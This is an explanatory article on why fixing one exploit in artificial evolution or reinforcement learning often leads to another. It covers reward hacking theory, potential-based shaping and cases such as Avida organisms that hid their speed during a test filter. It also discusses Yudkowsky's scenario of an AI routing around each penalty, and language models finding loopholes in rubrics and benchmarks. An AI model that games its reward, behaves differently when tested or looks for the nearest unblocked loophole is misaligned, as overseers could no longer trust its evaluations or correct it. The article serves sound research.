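# Successive exploits after fixes in artificial evolution and classic reinforcement learning

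## What counts as an exploit, a fix and a second exploit

In artificial evolution and reinforcement learning, a computer produces behaviour that nobody has programmed by hand. A researcher writes an automatic score, and the computer tries many behaviours and builds on those that score well. Someone who wants a simulated creature to walk might score it on its average speed over ten seconds. This often works, but sometimes the result is a tall, stiff creature that reaches a high speed by falling over. The researcher then usually changes the score or the simulator and runs the search again, and in some projects the second run produces another way of scoring well without walking. Researchers have shared such stories since at least the 1990s, mostly by word of mouth.

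### How the two methods raise a score

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidates, each a piece of data such as a list of numbers that sets how a robot moves its legs. The algorithm runs every candidate in a simulator, a program that imitates some physics or the rules of a game, and a fitness function gives the result a numerical score. The algorithm then copies the better-scoring candidates, changes the copies slightly at random, drops the worse ones and repeats the round, often hundreds of times. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) compares this to horse breeding. A breeder who wants speed mates the fastest horses, and a fitness function automates that choice.

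Some evolutionary systems have no fitness function. Instead, small self-copying programs compete for processor time or memory, and the fastest copiers fill the population. A researcher can still impose a rule, such as removing every mutant that copies itself faster than its parent. An exploit is then a behaviour that gets round the rule.

Reinforcement learning (RL) usually improves one agent over many attempts. At each step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and gets a number, the reward, from a reward function. Its policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, the sum of all rewards still to come:

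G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

A reinforcement learning agent is trained to maximize the sum R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ is the one after it, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Maximizing this sum can favor an exploit. Suppose γ is 0.99, a race gives 50 points once for finishing, and a loop on the track gives 1 point for every step the agent stays in it. The loop is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 and finishing is worth at most 50, so a well-trained agent will keep circling.

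Researchers often add small rewards of this sort on purpose. This practice, called reward shaping, gives an agent extra reward for intermediate progress so that it learns faster. In NetHack, a dungeon game, winning is so rare that a reward for winning alone gives the agent nothing to learn from. Entrants in a 2021 competition commonly used the game's own points as the reward instead. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that many high-scoring agents, which had no information about any other goal, stayed on the early levels and killed monsters.

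An evolutionary algorithm compares numbers and copies data, and nothing in it represents a goal such as walking. An RL agent receives a number at every step, which rates the action it took but doesn't show which action would have been right. In both cases, the program contains only as much of the researcher's goal as the researcher has managed to write into the score, the simulator and the tests.

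*Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (2026), a study of automated game testing, carried out 20 independent training runs on the ice-hockey video game NHL26, with the same reward for any goal, however the agent scored it. Every run settled on either a snapshot taken on the left of the goal or a backhand taken on the right. To make an agent look only for unwanted goals, the game's designers would have to reward those goals differently from the ones they approve of.

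### Telling an exploit from a success

An exploit is a behaviour that scores well through a bug or a loophole in the score but is not the intended behaviour. The intended behaviour is what the researcher wanted, according to the source. Other terms mean much the same thing. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses its title phrase for behaviour that satisfies the literal objective but misses the intended outcome. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses "reward hacking" for cases where an agent optimises a proxy reward and this leads to poor results on the true reward. In most recorded cases, nobody formally specified the true reward, which existed only as a sentence in a paper or as the researcher's reaction to a video.

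This makes the definition depend on human judgement. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the block over instead. They compare this with Move 37, an unorthodox move by the Go program AlphaGo in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, which experts came to admire. Both were unexpected ways of doing well by the stated objective. They place the two on one spectrum and acknowledge that no objective test separates them. The purpose of a project also matters. An odd shot that always scores is a nuisance to someone training a realistic hockey opponent but useful to someone testing the game.

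A high score looks the same whether or not it comes from an exploit. For this reason, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises practitioners to log measures of the real task separately from the training reward. An exploit is recorded only if somebody looked at the behaviour and disliked it. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, a 2026 study of people using AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary system in which a language model writes the random changes to a program, one user recalled that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating".

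### Where the hole lies, and what a fix changes

The hole may be in the simulator. If a simulated cart has to stop at a gate but the program checks for collisions only every tenth of a second, a fast enough cart passes through the gate between checks. The hole can also be in the fitness function or the reward. A delivery drone that earns a point for every parcel it sets down can earn forty points by setting down the same parcel forty times. Or the hole may be in the test data or the test procedure. If every test of a sorting program uses the same ten numbers, a program that only prints those ten in sorted order will pass.

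A fix is a change that a researcher makes to the simulator, score, data or rules to stop an exploit already observed. For the cart, the fix would be to check for collisions more often. For the drone, it would be to count each parcel only once in the score, and for the sorting program, it would be to use new numbers in every test. A change made for another reason, such as speeding up the simulation, is not a fix, even if it also stops an exploit.

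Real holes are harder to classify than invented ones. Dharna and colleagues use two categories, a flawed reward and an environment with too few constraints, and call the boundary between them fuzzy. In one of their examples, from the strategy game StarCraft II, RL agents were supposed to learn to fight small battles. The agents instead learned to leave the area in which they controlled their units, and the game's built-in program then took over and fought well. The researchers changed the boundary of the area so that the program could no longer step in, which makes this a hole in the environment. If the researchers had instead subtracted reward whenever the program took over, Dharna and colleagues would have classed the same exploit as a flawed reward, so the classification depends partly on which fix the researchers found convenient.

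Having a person supply the score complicates matters further. In one robotics experiment, people watched clips of a simulated hand and judged which looked closer to grasping an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be holding the object. The camera angle made this exploit possible, and the researchers' fix was to add visual cues for depth.

### Cases and their outcomes

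A case is one documented sequence of task, score, exploit, fix and outcome. Peter Krcah's work on simulated creatures, which Lehman and colleagues recount, has all five. The task was to jump, and the score was the greatest height the creature's centre of gravity reached. Some creatures scored well by being tall towers that never moved. As a fix, Krcah changed the score to the height gained by the block that started lowest. The outcome was a creature on a long pole that toppled head first and swung its foot into the air.

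That outcome is *another exploit*, one of four that a case can have. The second is *intended behaviour*. During work on the video game NERO, evolving robots wiggled up vertical walls, and after the developers fixed the bug in the game engine, the robots walked around the walls. The third is *project abandoned*, where the researchers give up. William Punch and a group of physicists used evolution to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the physicists ended the collaboration after getting results that broke the laws of physics in two different ways. The last is *outcome not reported*, for accounts that stop at the exploit or at the fix. An evolved lens system that beat earlier designs by a factor of two contained a lens more than 20 metres thick, and Lehman and colleagues don't report what happened next.

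Some projects carry more than one of these labels. The physicists patched their carbon model once, and that fix led to another exploit before they left. A project may also fail at one fix and succeed at the next, so the measured success rate depends on whether one counts fixes or projects.

### What is not a successive exploit

A successive exploit is a different exploit that appears after a fix has stopped an earlier one in the same project and task. Several other things can be mistaken for it when they are described briefly.

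An old exploit that survives an incomplete fix is not a second exploit. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) presents BenchJack, a tool that looks for exploits in the benchmarks on which developers test AI agents. After each patch, the study measured how often the original exploit still worked and, separately, how often BenchJack could exploit the patched benchmark by any means. The original exploits almost stopped working after a single patch, but some of the patched benchmarks could still be exploited, and only this second result is evidence of successive exploits.

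It is less clear what counts as a second exploit when the first one changes its appearance. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes language models that trained on simulated regulations while a patching process kept adding rules against the loopholes they found. The count of loopholes kept rising through 100 rounds, but many patches addressed only the wording, and later outputs often used the same mechanism in language that complied with the patch. Counting by mechanism therefore gives far fewer new exploits than counting by wording. Mechanism is the better criterion, but applying it requires enough detail to identify the mechanism, which a two-line anecdote may not provide.

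Exploits from different tasks can be mistaken for a sequence. In the early 1990s, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures for walking, swimming and jumping, and exploits appeared in all three tasks. In the walking task, some creatures fell over to gain speed. In the swimming task, some twitched through the water on free energy, which came from errors in the simulator's approximation of fast motion. In the jumping task, some knocked two of their own corners together and shot into the air. These are three separate cases, because each task had its own score and the fix to the walking task did not cause the twitching.

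The last source of confusion is an opponent, whose countermoves can look like fixes. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained two teams of RL agents at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek in a simulated yard with boxes and ramps. Hiders received +1 while all of them were out of sight and −1 otherwise, and seekers received the reverse. The agents first learned to run and chase. After about 25 million games, the hiders built shelters out of boxes. By about 100 million games, the seekers were using ramps to get over the walls, and by about 110 million, the hiders were locking the ramps away at the edge of the yard. At 380 million games, the seekers climbed from a locked ramp onto a box and "surfed" it to the shelter, which worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along whether or not they were touching the ground. The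 hiders then learned to lock every box.

Surfing is an exploit, and Baker and colleagues list it among the inaccuracies in the environment that their agents used. It came just after the other team's ramp defence, and no researcher intervened between the six stages. The researchers did make a fix earlier in the project. The yard originally had no edge, and hiders ran away indefinitely behind a wall they carried, so the researchers added a boundary and a penalty for going too far outside it. Surfing appeared after that fix, so it counts as an exploit after a fix. But this is poor evidence that the fix caused it, because seekers had no use for surfing until the hiders had taken the ramps away. *AgentGarten* (2026) reports similar strategies and counter-strategies from a pretrained agent in a game with one hider and one seeker. This fits the view that rivalry drives the sequence, although the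 agent may have absorbed descriptions of the 2019 result in pretraining.

### The two questions

With these distinctions, we can ask how often a fix led to the intended behaviour, and whether a record made mostly of anecdotes is enough to tell. To calculate that frequency, we would need to know how many fixes researchers tried in total, including the dull ones.

*Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) gives an example of such a count from work on language models. It covers rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a program uses to grade written answers. An automated adversary attacked each rubric and a repair step patched it. When the adversary attacked again, it found a new exploit in 247 of 293 first-round cases (84%), and a second round of repairs patched those. Over all the repairs, the exploit's average lead over the honest answer fell from 0.43 to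 0.01. The honest answer still scored higher on only 33% of these tasks, up from 0.1%.

Those percentages do not apply to walking creatures or boat races. The adversary's only task was to find a new exploit, whereas an ordinary evolutionary run finds one only if the exploit happens to score better than the intended behaviour. The older cases also have no total comparable to the 293. The published collections selected their stories for surprise, and a fix that worked at the first attempt may never have been published.

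## What theory says about closing one loophole

Suppose a search can produce only four behaviours. Exploit A scores 100, exploit B scores 60, the intended behaviour scores 40 and standing still scores 0. A search that always finds the highest score will produce A. If the researcher makes A impossible, the search will produce B, and if the researcher then makes B impossible too, it will produce the intended behaviour. In general, the researcher needs one fix for each exploit that the search can reach and that scores higher than the intended behaviour.

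B already existed before the first fix and scored 60, but nobody noticed it because A scored higher. When B turns up, the researcher learns that there was at least one more exploit to close, but not how many are left. The best score should fall with each fix, here from 100 to 60 to 40. If it rises, either the fix created a new exploit or the earlier search missed a higher-scoring strategy.

This way of counting assumes that each fix closes exactly one exploit, closes it completely and changes nothing else. Real fixes can violate these assumptions, for example by closing several exploits that share a mechanism. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* compared loopholes found by RL with loopholes found by EvoPrompt, a method that evolves the wording of prompts. Both kinds needed about the same number of patches when each loophole was patched separately. But when the patches were pooled,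 many EvoPrompt loopholes that had looked independent quickly stopped working, while the RL loopholes lasted much longer.

A fix may also weaken an exploit without closing it. A penalty of 30 lowers A's score from 100 to 70, which is still the highest. In the rubric experiments of *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, an exploit's normalised lead over the honest answer averaged 0.40 when the system detected it, and each new grading criterion removed 0.23 on average. The system accepted 1,451 new criteria for 540 exploits, or about 2.7 per exploit.

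Most of those criteria (1,175) were positive, meaning they added points for good content. In the four-behaviour example, this is like giving the intended behaviour a bonus of 70. That single fix raises its score from 40 to 110, above both exploits, as long as the exploits can't earn the bonus too. A fix can also lower the intended behaviour's score. A penalty for leaning forward, meant to stop creatures from falling over, might take a genuine walk from 40 to −5, and standing still would then have the highest score.

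### What the search can reach

Evolutionary algorithms and RL agents work mostly by small changes, rather than by checking every possible behaviour and picking the best. Suppose a creature that topples forward scores 20 and a walking creature scores 40, but every creature halfway between the two scores about 10. A population of topplers will tend to keep toppling, because each small change towards walking lowers the score. In Tim Taylor and Colm Massey's experiments with simulated creatures, some populations got stuck on poor solutions.

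Toppling is an exploit that scores less than the intended behaviour, so by the simple count no fixes are needed. But the creature still falls over. Making toppling worthless might help, since selection would no longer keep the population there. Larger random changes or a different starting population might also help, without any change to the score.

A search's limited reach can also protect the researcher. An exploit with a reward of 500 does no harm if it requires an exact sequence of 200 actions that the search never tries. This protection lasts only until someone improves the search. Skalse and colleagues give the example of Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot that RL researchers had studied for years. In 2021, with the task unchanged, a group found a cartwheeling behaviour that beat earlier scores by so much that it broke the simulator.

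The starting point of the second search also affects what it finds. After a fix, some researchers restart from random candidates, and others continue from the population or policy that learned the exploit. If they continue, the easiest behaviours to reach are variations on the exploit they just blocked.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

In *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argues that when a search is blocked from one solution, it will often find another close to it. His argument concerns future AI systems much more capable than a walking robot, but it is general enough to try applying to one.

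His example is an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and takes out the garbage, but as it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin. The programmers notice in time and add a penalty of 100 units for giving humans heroin, so the AI plans to give them cocaine instead. They penalise every drug on the official schedules, and it plans to research a new one. They penalise forcing any psychoactive drug on people, and it plans to build a separate machine to do so. After further patches against paying humans to give the drugs and against advertising them, the AI goes back to taking out the garbage, and the problem seems solved. Later, when it is too capable for anyone to edit its goal, it considers altering human brains directly.

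Each penalty removes some options but leaves the original goal in place. Whatever made heroin attractive under that goal also makes the closest permitted substitute attractive, so we should expect the second exploit to resemble the first. The simple ranking doesn't imply this resemblance, because B could be anything that scores 60.

Yudkowsky's story also differs from the ranking because its list of options keeps growing. After some patches, his AI behaves well until it becomes capable of thinking of the next exploit. A researcher who fixes a simulator and reruns the same algorithm for the same number of generations has an easier problem, because the search is no stronger than before. If the fix leads to the intended behaviour, that result holds for a search of that strength.

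Arbital lists the conditions under which fixing one exploit should lead to another. A search must select options by some criterion, so that when one option is blocked, a similar one can still satisfy it. Evolution and reinforcement learning both meet this condition, since a typical fix changes one term in the score and leaves the rest unchanged.

The domain also has to be too rich for anyone to list all the relevant options similar to the blocked one. Yudkowsky's counterexample is tic-tac-toe. If a program must not play in the centre, we can check every other square and confirm that none of them amounts to playing there.

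Finally, the programmers must lack an exact definition of what they want. Chess is too complicated for humans to identify every good move, but programmers can define a win exactly, so they don't have to write endless patches against bad positions. A weak chess program could still show the pattern on a small scale. If it keeps needlessly moving its queen to the right edge of the board, banning that may lead it to move the queen to the left edge instead.

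A small simulator may meet these conditions only in part. A creature with a dozen joints has more possible movements than anyone could list, which supports the argument. But the number of distinct ways to score without doing the task matters more, and a simple simulator may have only a few. The goal may also be exact, as with "reach the flag", though "walk naturally" is harder to define.

The kind of fix matters even more. In Yudkowsky's story every patch is a penalty, so heroin still produces happiness. When a programmer repairs a faulty collision check, no behaviour can get free energy from it any more, including behaviours nobody has thought of. Two cases from the previous section illustrate this difference but can't establish it. The repair to NERO's game engine led to the intended behaviour, while Krcah's new score for jumping led to another exploit.

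The direct evidence in the Arbital entry is about people. When a law bans a profitable practice, businesses often move to something just inside the letter of the law. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, language models preserved old loopholes in new wording, most clearly under simulated patent and credit-card rules. This supports the argument in a setting rich enough to meet all its conditions, but is weaker evidence about a setting with three bugs.

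In the discussion below the entry, a commenter named Paul agreed that maximising a goal with ad hoc penalties "looks totally doomed", but he doubted that anyone would build advanced AI that way. Yudkowsky suspected that the alternatives would turn out to maximise something too. This disagreement hardly matters for artificial evolution and classic RL, because researchers in both fields have built many systems that maximise a goal with ad hoc penalties.

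### Extra reward that cancels out

Reward shaping is a common source of exploits, and there is a fix for it with a mathematical guarantee. The standard example of the problem comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), in which an agent was trained to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The bicycle "drove in circles with a radius of 20–50 meters" around its starting point, according to their description, quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture on shaping theory, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. They noted that their reward function rewarded this behaviour. According to their abstract, they later solved the combined problem of balancing and reaching the goal.

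Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) tell the story differently. In their version, the extra reward is for balancing, and the agent may ride in circles if turning towards the goal is risky. The two versions need different fixes. A penalty for riding away from the goal would remove the net reward for circling in the original version, but an agent that earns a point for every second it stays upright would still gain from circling.

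Klassen's lecture gives simple numbers for the original version. Every step subtracts 1 point, reaching the goal adds 100, and every step in the right direction adds an extra 3. Suppose the goal is 10 steps away and a full circle takes eight steps, four towards the goal and four away from it. Riding straight to the goal earns 10 × (3 − 1) + 100 = 120. A circle earns 4 × 3 − 8 = 4. If later rewards count as much as early ones, riding one more circle before heading for the goal always increases the total.

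Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out what kind of extra reward avoids this. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be higher the closer the state is to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor from the previous section. If γ is 1, the extra reward is just the change in potential, and the changes around any closed loop add up to zero.

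For the bicycle, let the potential be −3 times the number of steps to the goal. A step towards the goal now earns 3 extra points and a step away loses 3. A circle earns 12 − 12 − 8 = −8, the same as without shaping. Riding straight to the goal still earns 120, and riding one circle first earns 112. Without shaping, the totals would be 90 and 82. Shaping adds 30 points to both, so riding straight to the goal remains the better route.

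The same thing happens for every possible route. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, its extra rewards add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = −Φ(s₀)

Each potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so only −Φ(s₀) is left. The agent does not control where it starts, so shaping shifts the expected return of every policy by the same amount. For the bicycle, Φ(s₀) is −30, which accounts for the 30 extra points. When γ is 1, the proof also requires that every policy eventually reach a final state and that the potential of that state be zero.

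Discounting can make a harmless reward look like a loophole. With γ at 0.99, a bicycle that stands still 10 steps from the goal earns 0.99 × (−30) + 30 = 0.3 extra points at every step. Over an endless run, the discounted total is 0.3/0.01 = 30 points, the same extra total that a bicycle earns by riding straight to the goal.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the environment, any other change to the reward may make the wrong policy optimal, except multiplying all rewards by a positive constant. A shaping reward of another form can still be harmless in a particular task, but there is no general guarantee that it will be.

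In another often-repeated story, a soccer robot earned extra reward for touching the ball and learned to vibrate against it so that it touched it repeatedly. According to the slides from Brown University, the reward for touching the ball accumulates until it outweighs the reward the designer cares about. If the potential is instead 1 when the robot has the ball and 0 when it does not, and γ is 1, the robot gains a point for getting the ball and loses a point for letting it go, so vibrating earns nothing.

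The guarantee covers only the extra reward. If the base reward already favours an exploit, potential-based shaping preserves it. In the race from the previous section, circling was worth 100 and finishing at most 50, and no choice of potential can reverse that order. Shaping would likewise preserve an exploit that relies on a simulator bug letting the bicycle gain speed from nothing.

This also means that some apparent fixes cannot work. If a researcher subtracts 5 points when the racing agent enters the loop and adds them back when it leaves, the agent's best policy stays the same, because this is a change in potential. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result of Ng and colleagues by describing all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies in a given task. A researcher has to make a change outside this set to remove an exploit that is already optimal.

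The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the agent will find the best policy. Shaping is meant to change what is easy to learn, and a good potential can help a great deal. The ideal potential of a state is the best return the agent could get from there, but knowing that would make training largely unnecessary, so in practice researchers use estimates. In one test, the agent lost 1 point per step as it crossed a grid, and each attempted move went in the chosen direction with probability 0.8. The potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, a rough estimate of the best return from each state.

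### Whether a patched reward can be safe

Most exploits don't come from shaping alone. Skalse and colleagues asked a broader question: when is it safe to optimise any imperfect reward? Take a true reward, which captures what the researcher wants, and a proxy, which is the reward the agent actually gets. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of a policy π under the true reward, and J₂(π) for its expected return under the proxy. The two rewards are *hackable*, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

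J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

That is, π scores higher, but π′ is better under the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are *unhackable*, and moving to a higher-scoring policy never lowers the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each really worth 1 point. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, even though those two rooms are really worth more. Small changes in the rooms' real values can also determine whether a proxy is hackable. If the proxy gives 1 point for each room and the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, it is unhackable. If the kitchen is really worth 3 points instead, the same proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic and the bedroom scores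 2 and cleaning the kitchen scores 1, even though the attic and the bedroom are really worth only 2.5 together.

The main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning that one can start from some policy in the set and adjust its action probabilities slightly in any direction without leaving the set. On such a set, an unhackable proxy must either give every policy the same score or rank the policies exactly as the true reward does. The theorem covers the set of all policies, the set of policies whose scores are close to the best, and the set of policies that nearly always take the same action in a given state.

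A policy's return is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward for each one times the discounted number of times the agent is expected to take that action there. Return is therefore a linear function of these visit counts, and each reward function sets the direction in which return rises fastest. If two reward functions set different directions, some change in the visit counts raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. A policy that can change a little in any direction can make that change.

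For a finite set of policies, such as those that never act at random, Skalse and colleagues proved a more favorable result: for any true reward, there is an unhackable proxy that is not constant and does not simply reproduce the true reward's ranking of the policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found a small gap in that proof and added the missing condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on a single line. The theorem guarantees that such a proxy exists, but the researcher's own proxy may well not be one.

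Each fix to the reward produces a new proxy, and the main theorem applies to every one. After any finite series of fixes, the last proxy is still hackable unless it reproduces the true ranking exactly or is constant. Ad hoc patches, however many, will therefore not ordinarily produce a reward that is safe to optimise without checking the results.

This is consistent with the opening example, where two fixes were enough, because hackability depends on every pair of policies, while a successful search depends mainly on the top of the ranking. Suppose that after two fixes the intended behaviour scores 40, a third exploit scores 30 and a clumsy but genuine walk scores 20. The reward is hackable because the exploit scores higher than the genuine walk, but a search that finds the best score will still produce the intended behaviour.

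Skalse and colleagues likewise write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They call their definition arguably too strict, because it treats a reward as hackable even when the only problem is that something wonderful gets a low score, such as a dishwashing robot that could solve climate change. They suggest that later work weigh each wrongly ordered pair by how likely the search is to find it. Until someone does that, we can't use the theorem to calculate a success rate for fixes.

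The theorem also assumes a fixed environment, so it does not directly cover bugs in a simulator. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* keeps the reward fixed instead and compares the simulated physics with the true physics. The simulator is exploitable if some policy does better than another in simulation but worse in reality. For sets of policies that leave room for small variations, this is again essentially unavoidable in any simulator that ranks policies differently from reality, except when every policy scores the same. Removing one bug from an imperfect simulator therefore usually leaves it exploitable.

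Any exploitable pair of simulators can be turned into a hackable pair of rewards, but not the reverse. For example, if an agent always presses the same button and its reward depends only on that button, an error in the reward can affect its score but an error in the simulated physics can't. With a finite set of policies, the guarantee that a safe but imperfect version exists holds for rewards but not for simulators. As a partial remedy, the paper uses a looser definition of exploitation that tolerates some error, and derives a planning horizon within which exploitation cannot occur.

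Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) offer a more hopeful result in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. They note that a reward can lead to terrible behaviour even when it is wrong about only a few transitions (steps from one state to the next). Their method trains an agent on the current reward and pairs its runs with those of a reference policy, such as one already in use. A person chooses the better run in each pair, the method learns a correction to the original reward from these choices, and the cycle repeats.

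Where the original reward matches the person's preference, the method is meant to leave it unchanged. Where they differ, the method tends to lower the reward for the worse run rather than raise it for the better one. This makes sense if the original reward's errors are mostly rewards that are too high, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think most of the examples collected by Krakovna and colleagues are of this kind.

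The opening example shows why scores that are too high are easier to fix than scores that are too low. Suppose that no behaviour scores below its true value, and that each fix lowers the top exploit's score to its true value. If the list of behaviours is finite, the top score will eventually be accurate. Every other behaviour scores no higher than that and is worth no more than its score, so the top behaviour is truly the best. If some scores are too low, the argument fails, because a better behaviour may have a low score and go unnoticed.

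Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove a guarantee that does not depend on overpayment, for a variant of their method that explores more widely. As the number of rounds grows, the agent's average shortfall per round from the best policy shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, and that the true return is a weighted sum of features the designer already knows. For a delivery robot, these features might be parcels delivered, distance travelled and collisions. In Yudkowsky's story the programmers have no such list, and each patch fails because of something they had not thought to include.

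Neither assumption describes a researcher who watches a video, edits the reward by hand and tries again. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conjecture that this process can eventually produce a usable reward, though slowly and only with expertise in RL.

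## Case reports: evolving programs, digital organisms and molecules

Researchers who patch a search by hand seldom publish what happened between patches. Charles Ofria, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, has given one of the fuller accounts. He works with Avida, a system of small self-copying programs, and for one experiment he needed the programs to stop getting faster. His first filter against faster mutants failed, and so did his repair of it, but a different kind of filter worked.

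### Avida: hiding speed from a test

An Avida experiment typically starts with a program of about 50 instructions that can only copy itself. The copying is unreliable, so mutants appear. Avida also gives numbers to the programs, which its users call organisms. If an organism performs a task with those numbers, such as adding two of them, Avida runs its code faster, so it leaves more copies.

Ofria was studying populations with high mutation rates. Organisms can do well there by performing tasks, which makes them faster, or by having a genome that most mutations don't damage much. He wanted to study robustness to mutation by itself, so he had to stop the organisms from gaining speed. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, put the mutant in an isolated test environment and measured how fast it replicated. It deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent and returned the others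 to the population. According to Lehman and colleagues, replication rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise.

The test environment always supplied the same numbers. Some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those numbers and to replicate normally when they received any others. The filter deleted only mutants that replicated faster than their parents, so it did not delete organisms that stopped replicating during the test.

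To fix this, Ofria drew the test numbers from the same random distribution as those in the ordinary environment, so that nothing distinguished the two. This helped, but replication rates still rose. The organisms now only sometimes performed the tasks that gave them speed.

A simplified calculation shows why this pays. Suppose an organism performs the task with probability p, independently each time. It passes the test if it happens not to perform the task there, which has probability 1 − p. It then benefits in the ordinary environment if it does perform the task, which has probability p. The chance of both is

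p(1 − p)

The product p(1 − p) is 0.09 when p is 0.1 or 0.9. It peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5, where the derivative 1 − 2p equals zero. It falls to zero at p = 0 and p = 1, because an organism that never performs the task gains nothing by getting past the filter, and one that always performs it never gets past.

The formula counts one test and one opportunity to benefit, but an organism that passes the test goes on to leave descendants. Ofria's set-up tested only mutants, not exact copies. An organism with p = 0.9 passes only one time in ten, but its exact copies then get the extra speed nine times out of ten. If mutations are rare enough, p = 0.9 may therefore work better than p = 0.5. Ofria's account gives no measured probabilities, so we can't tell which value of p the population settled on.

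The fix that finally worked tracked replication rates along each line of descent and eliminated, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors. Organisms now had to replicate no faster than their ancestors in the environment where they actually lived, as Ofria had wanted from the start, so appearing slow in a separate test no longer helped them.

Randomising the test numbers led to another exploit, and tracking lineages led to the intended behaviour. In both exploits, the organisms hid their speed during a test, which fits Yudkowsky's argument that a search blocked from one solution often finds another near it. The second counts as a successive exploit by the definition used here, because organisms could no longer pass by recognising the test numbers and instead passed by performing a task at random. The two are similar enough that they could also be called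 versions of a single exploit.

Exploits were especially hard to patch in Avida. In most cases in the literature, the researcher rewards the intended behaviour, but something else earns more. Ofria instead wanted replication rates to stay the same in a system where faster replicators automatically take over. Any faster organism that escaped deletion would outcompete those that behaved as intended, however clumsy its method. Blocking one way of escaping therefore left every other way just as advantageous.

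All of this rests on Ofria's own account. In a magazine article about Avida (Zimmer, 2005), Ofria describes the same experiment as something he did "not long ago". In that version the organisms recognise the test and "play dead", and the story ends with Ofria complaining that he can't get them to stop adapting. He mentions neither the random performance of tasks nor the lineage filter. Playing dead also meant that the organisms stopped processing numbers in the 2005 version, but that they stopped replicating in the 2018 collection.

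The 2018 version links the research to a 2001 paper in *Nature* by Claus Wilke, Ofria and three others, about evolution at high mutation rates. If the episode belongs to that project, the full story appeared about 17 years after that paper. The 2018 version omits the number of runs and whether Ofria restarted from a fresh ancestor after each fix. Restarting would matter because a population already full of organisms that play dead may be only a few mutations away from playing dead at random.

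### Randomising the order of food and poison

In a project on learning, Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune applied almost the same fix as Ofria and needed no other. They were evolving small neural networks to control a simulated animal that meets one item at a time and either eats it or leaves it. Which items are food and which are poison changes from one generation to the next, so evolution can't build in the answers, and the animal has to try items and remember the results.

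Lehman and colleagues report that in an early version of the experiment, some networks did very well with almost no connections and while ignoring most of their input. They could not see which item was in front of them, but the program always alternated food and poison, so an animal could get everything right by eating every second item. The networks did this by reversing their most recent reward. The researchers then put the items in random order, which easily solved the problem, according to the collection.

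*Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* (Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes the published version of the experiment. Each day, the animal meets four items in random order, two of them food and two poison. After five days the season changes and four other items replace them, and after five more days the first four return. The two seasons make a year, and a lifetime lasts three years. An animal that eats everything, or nothing, scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. The paper presents the random order as part of the design and does not mention that it was a fix for an earlier exploit.

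Random order doesn't remove the old pattern completely. Because each day contains exactly two items of each kind, any item after the day's first differs in kind from the one before it with probability 2/3. For the first item of the day the probability is 1/2. An animal that always guessed "the opposite of last time", and somehow knew what last time's item had been even if it had not eaten it, would therefore be right in

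(1/2 + 3 × 2/3) / 4 = 62.5%

of its choices. With strict alternation the same rule is right every time. The exploit still beats eating everything, but it now scores far below real learning, and that is all a fix has to achieve when the researcher rewards the intended behaviour.

The search may still fail to find the intended behaviour. Ellefsen and colleagues ran 100 evolution experiments in each of two conditions, for 20,000 generations each. When selection penalised networks for having many connections as well as rewarding performance, the best networks had a median score of 0.94. Without this penalty, the median was 0.78, and in many runs the best network never learned the items of one or both seasons. In preliminary trials, neither condition reliably produced working networks unless the algorithm rewarded networks for behaving differently from the rest of the population.

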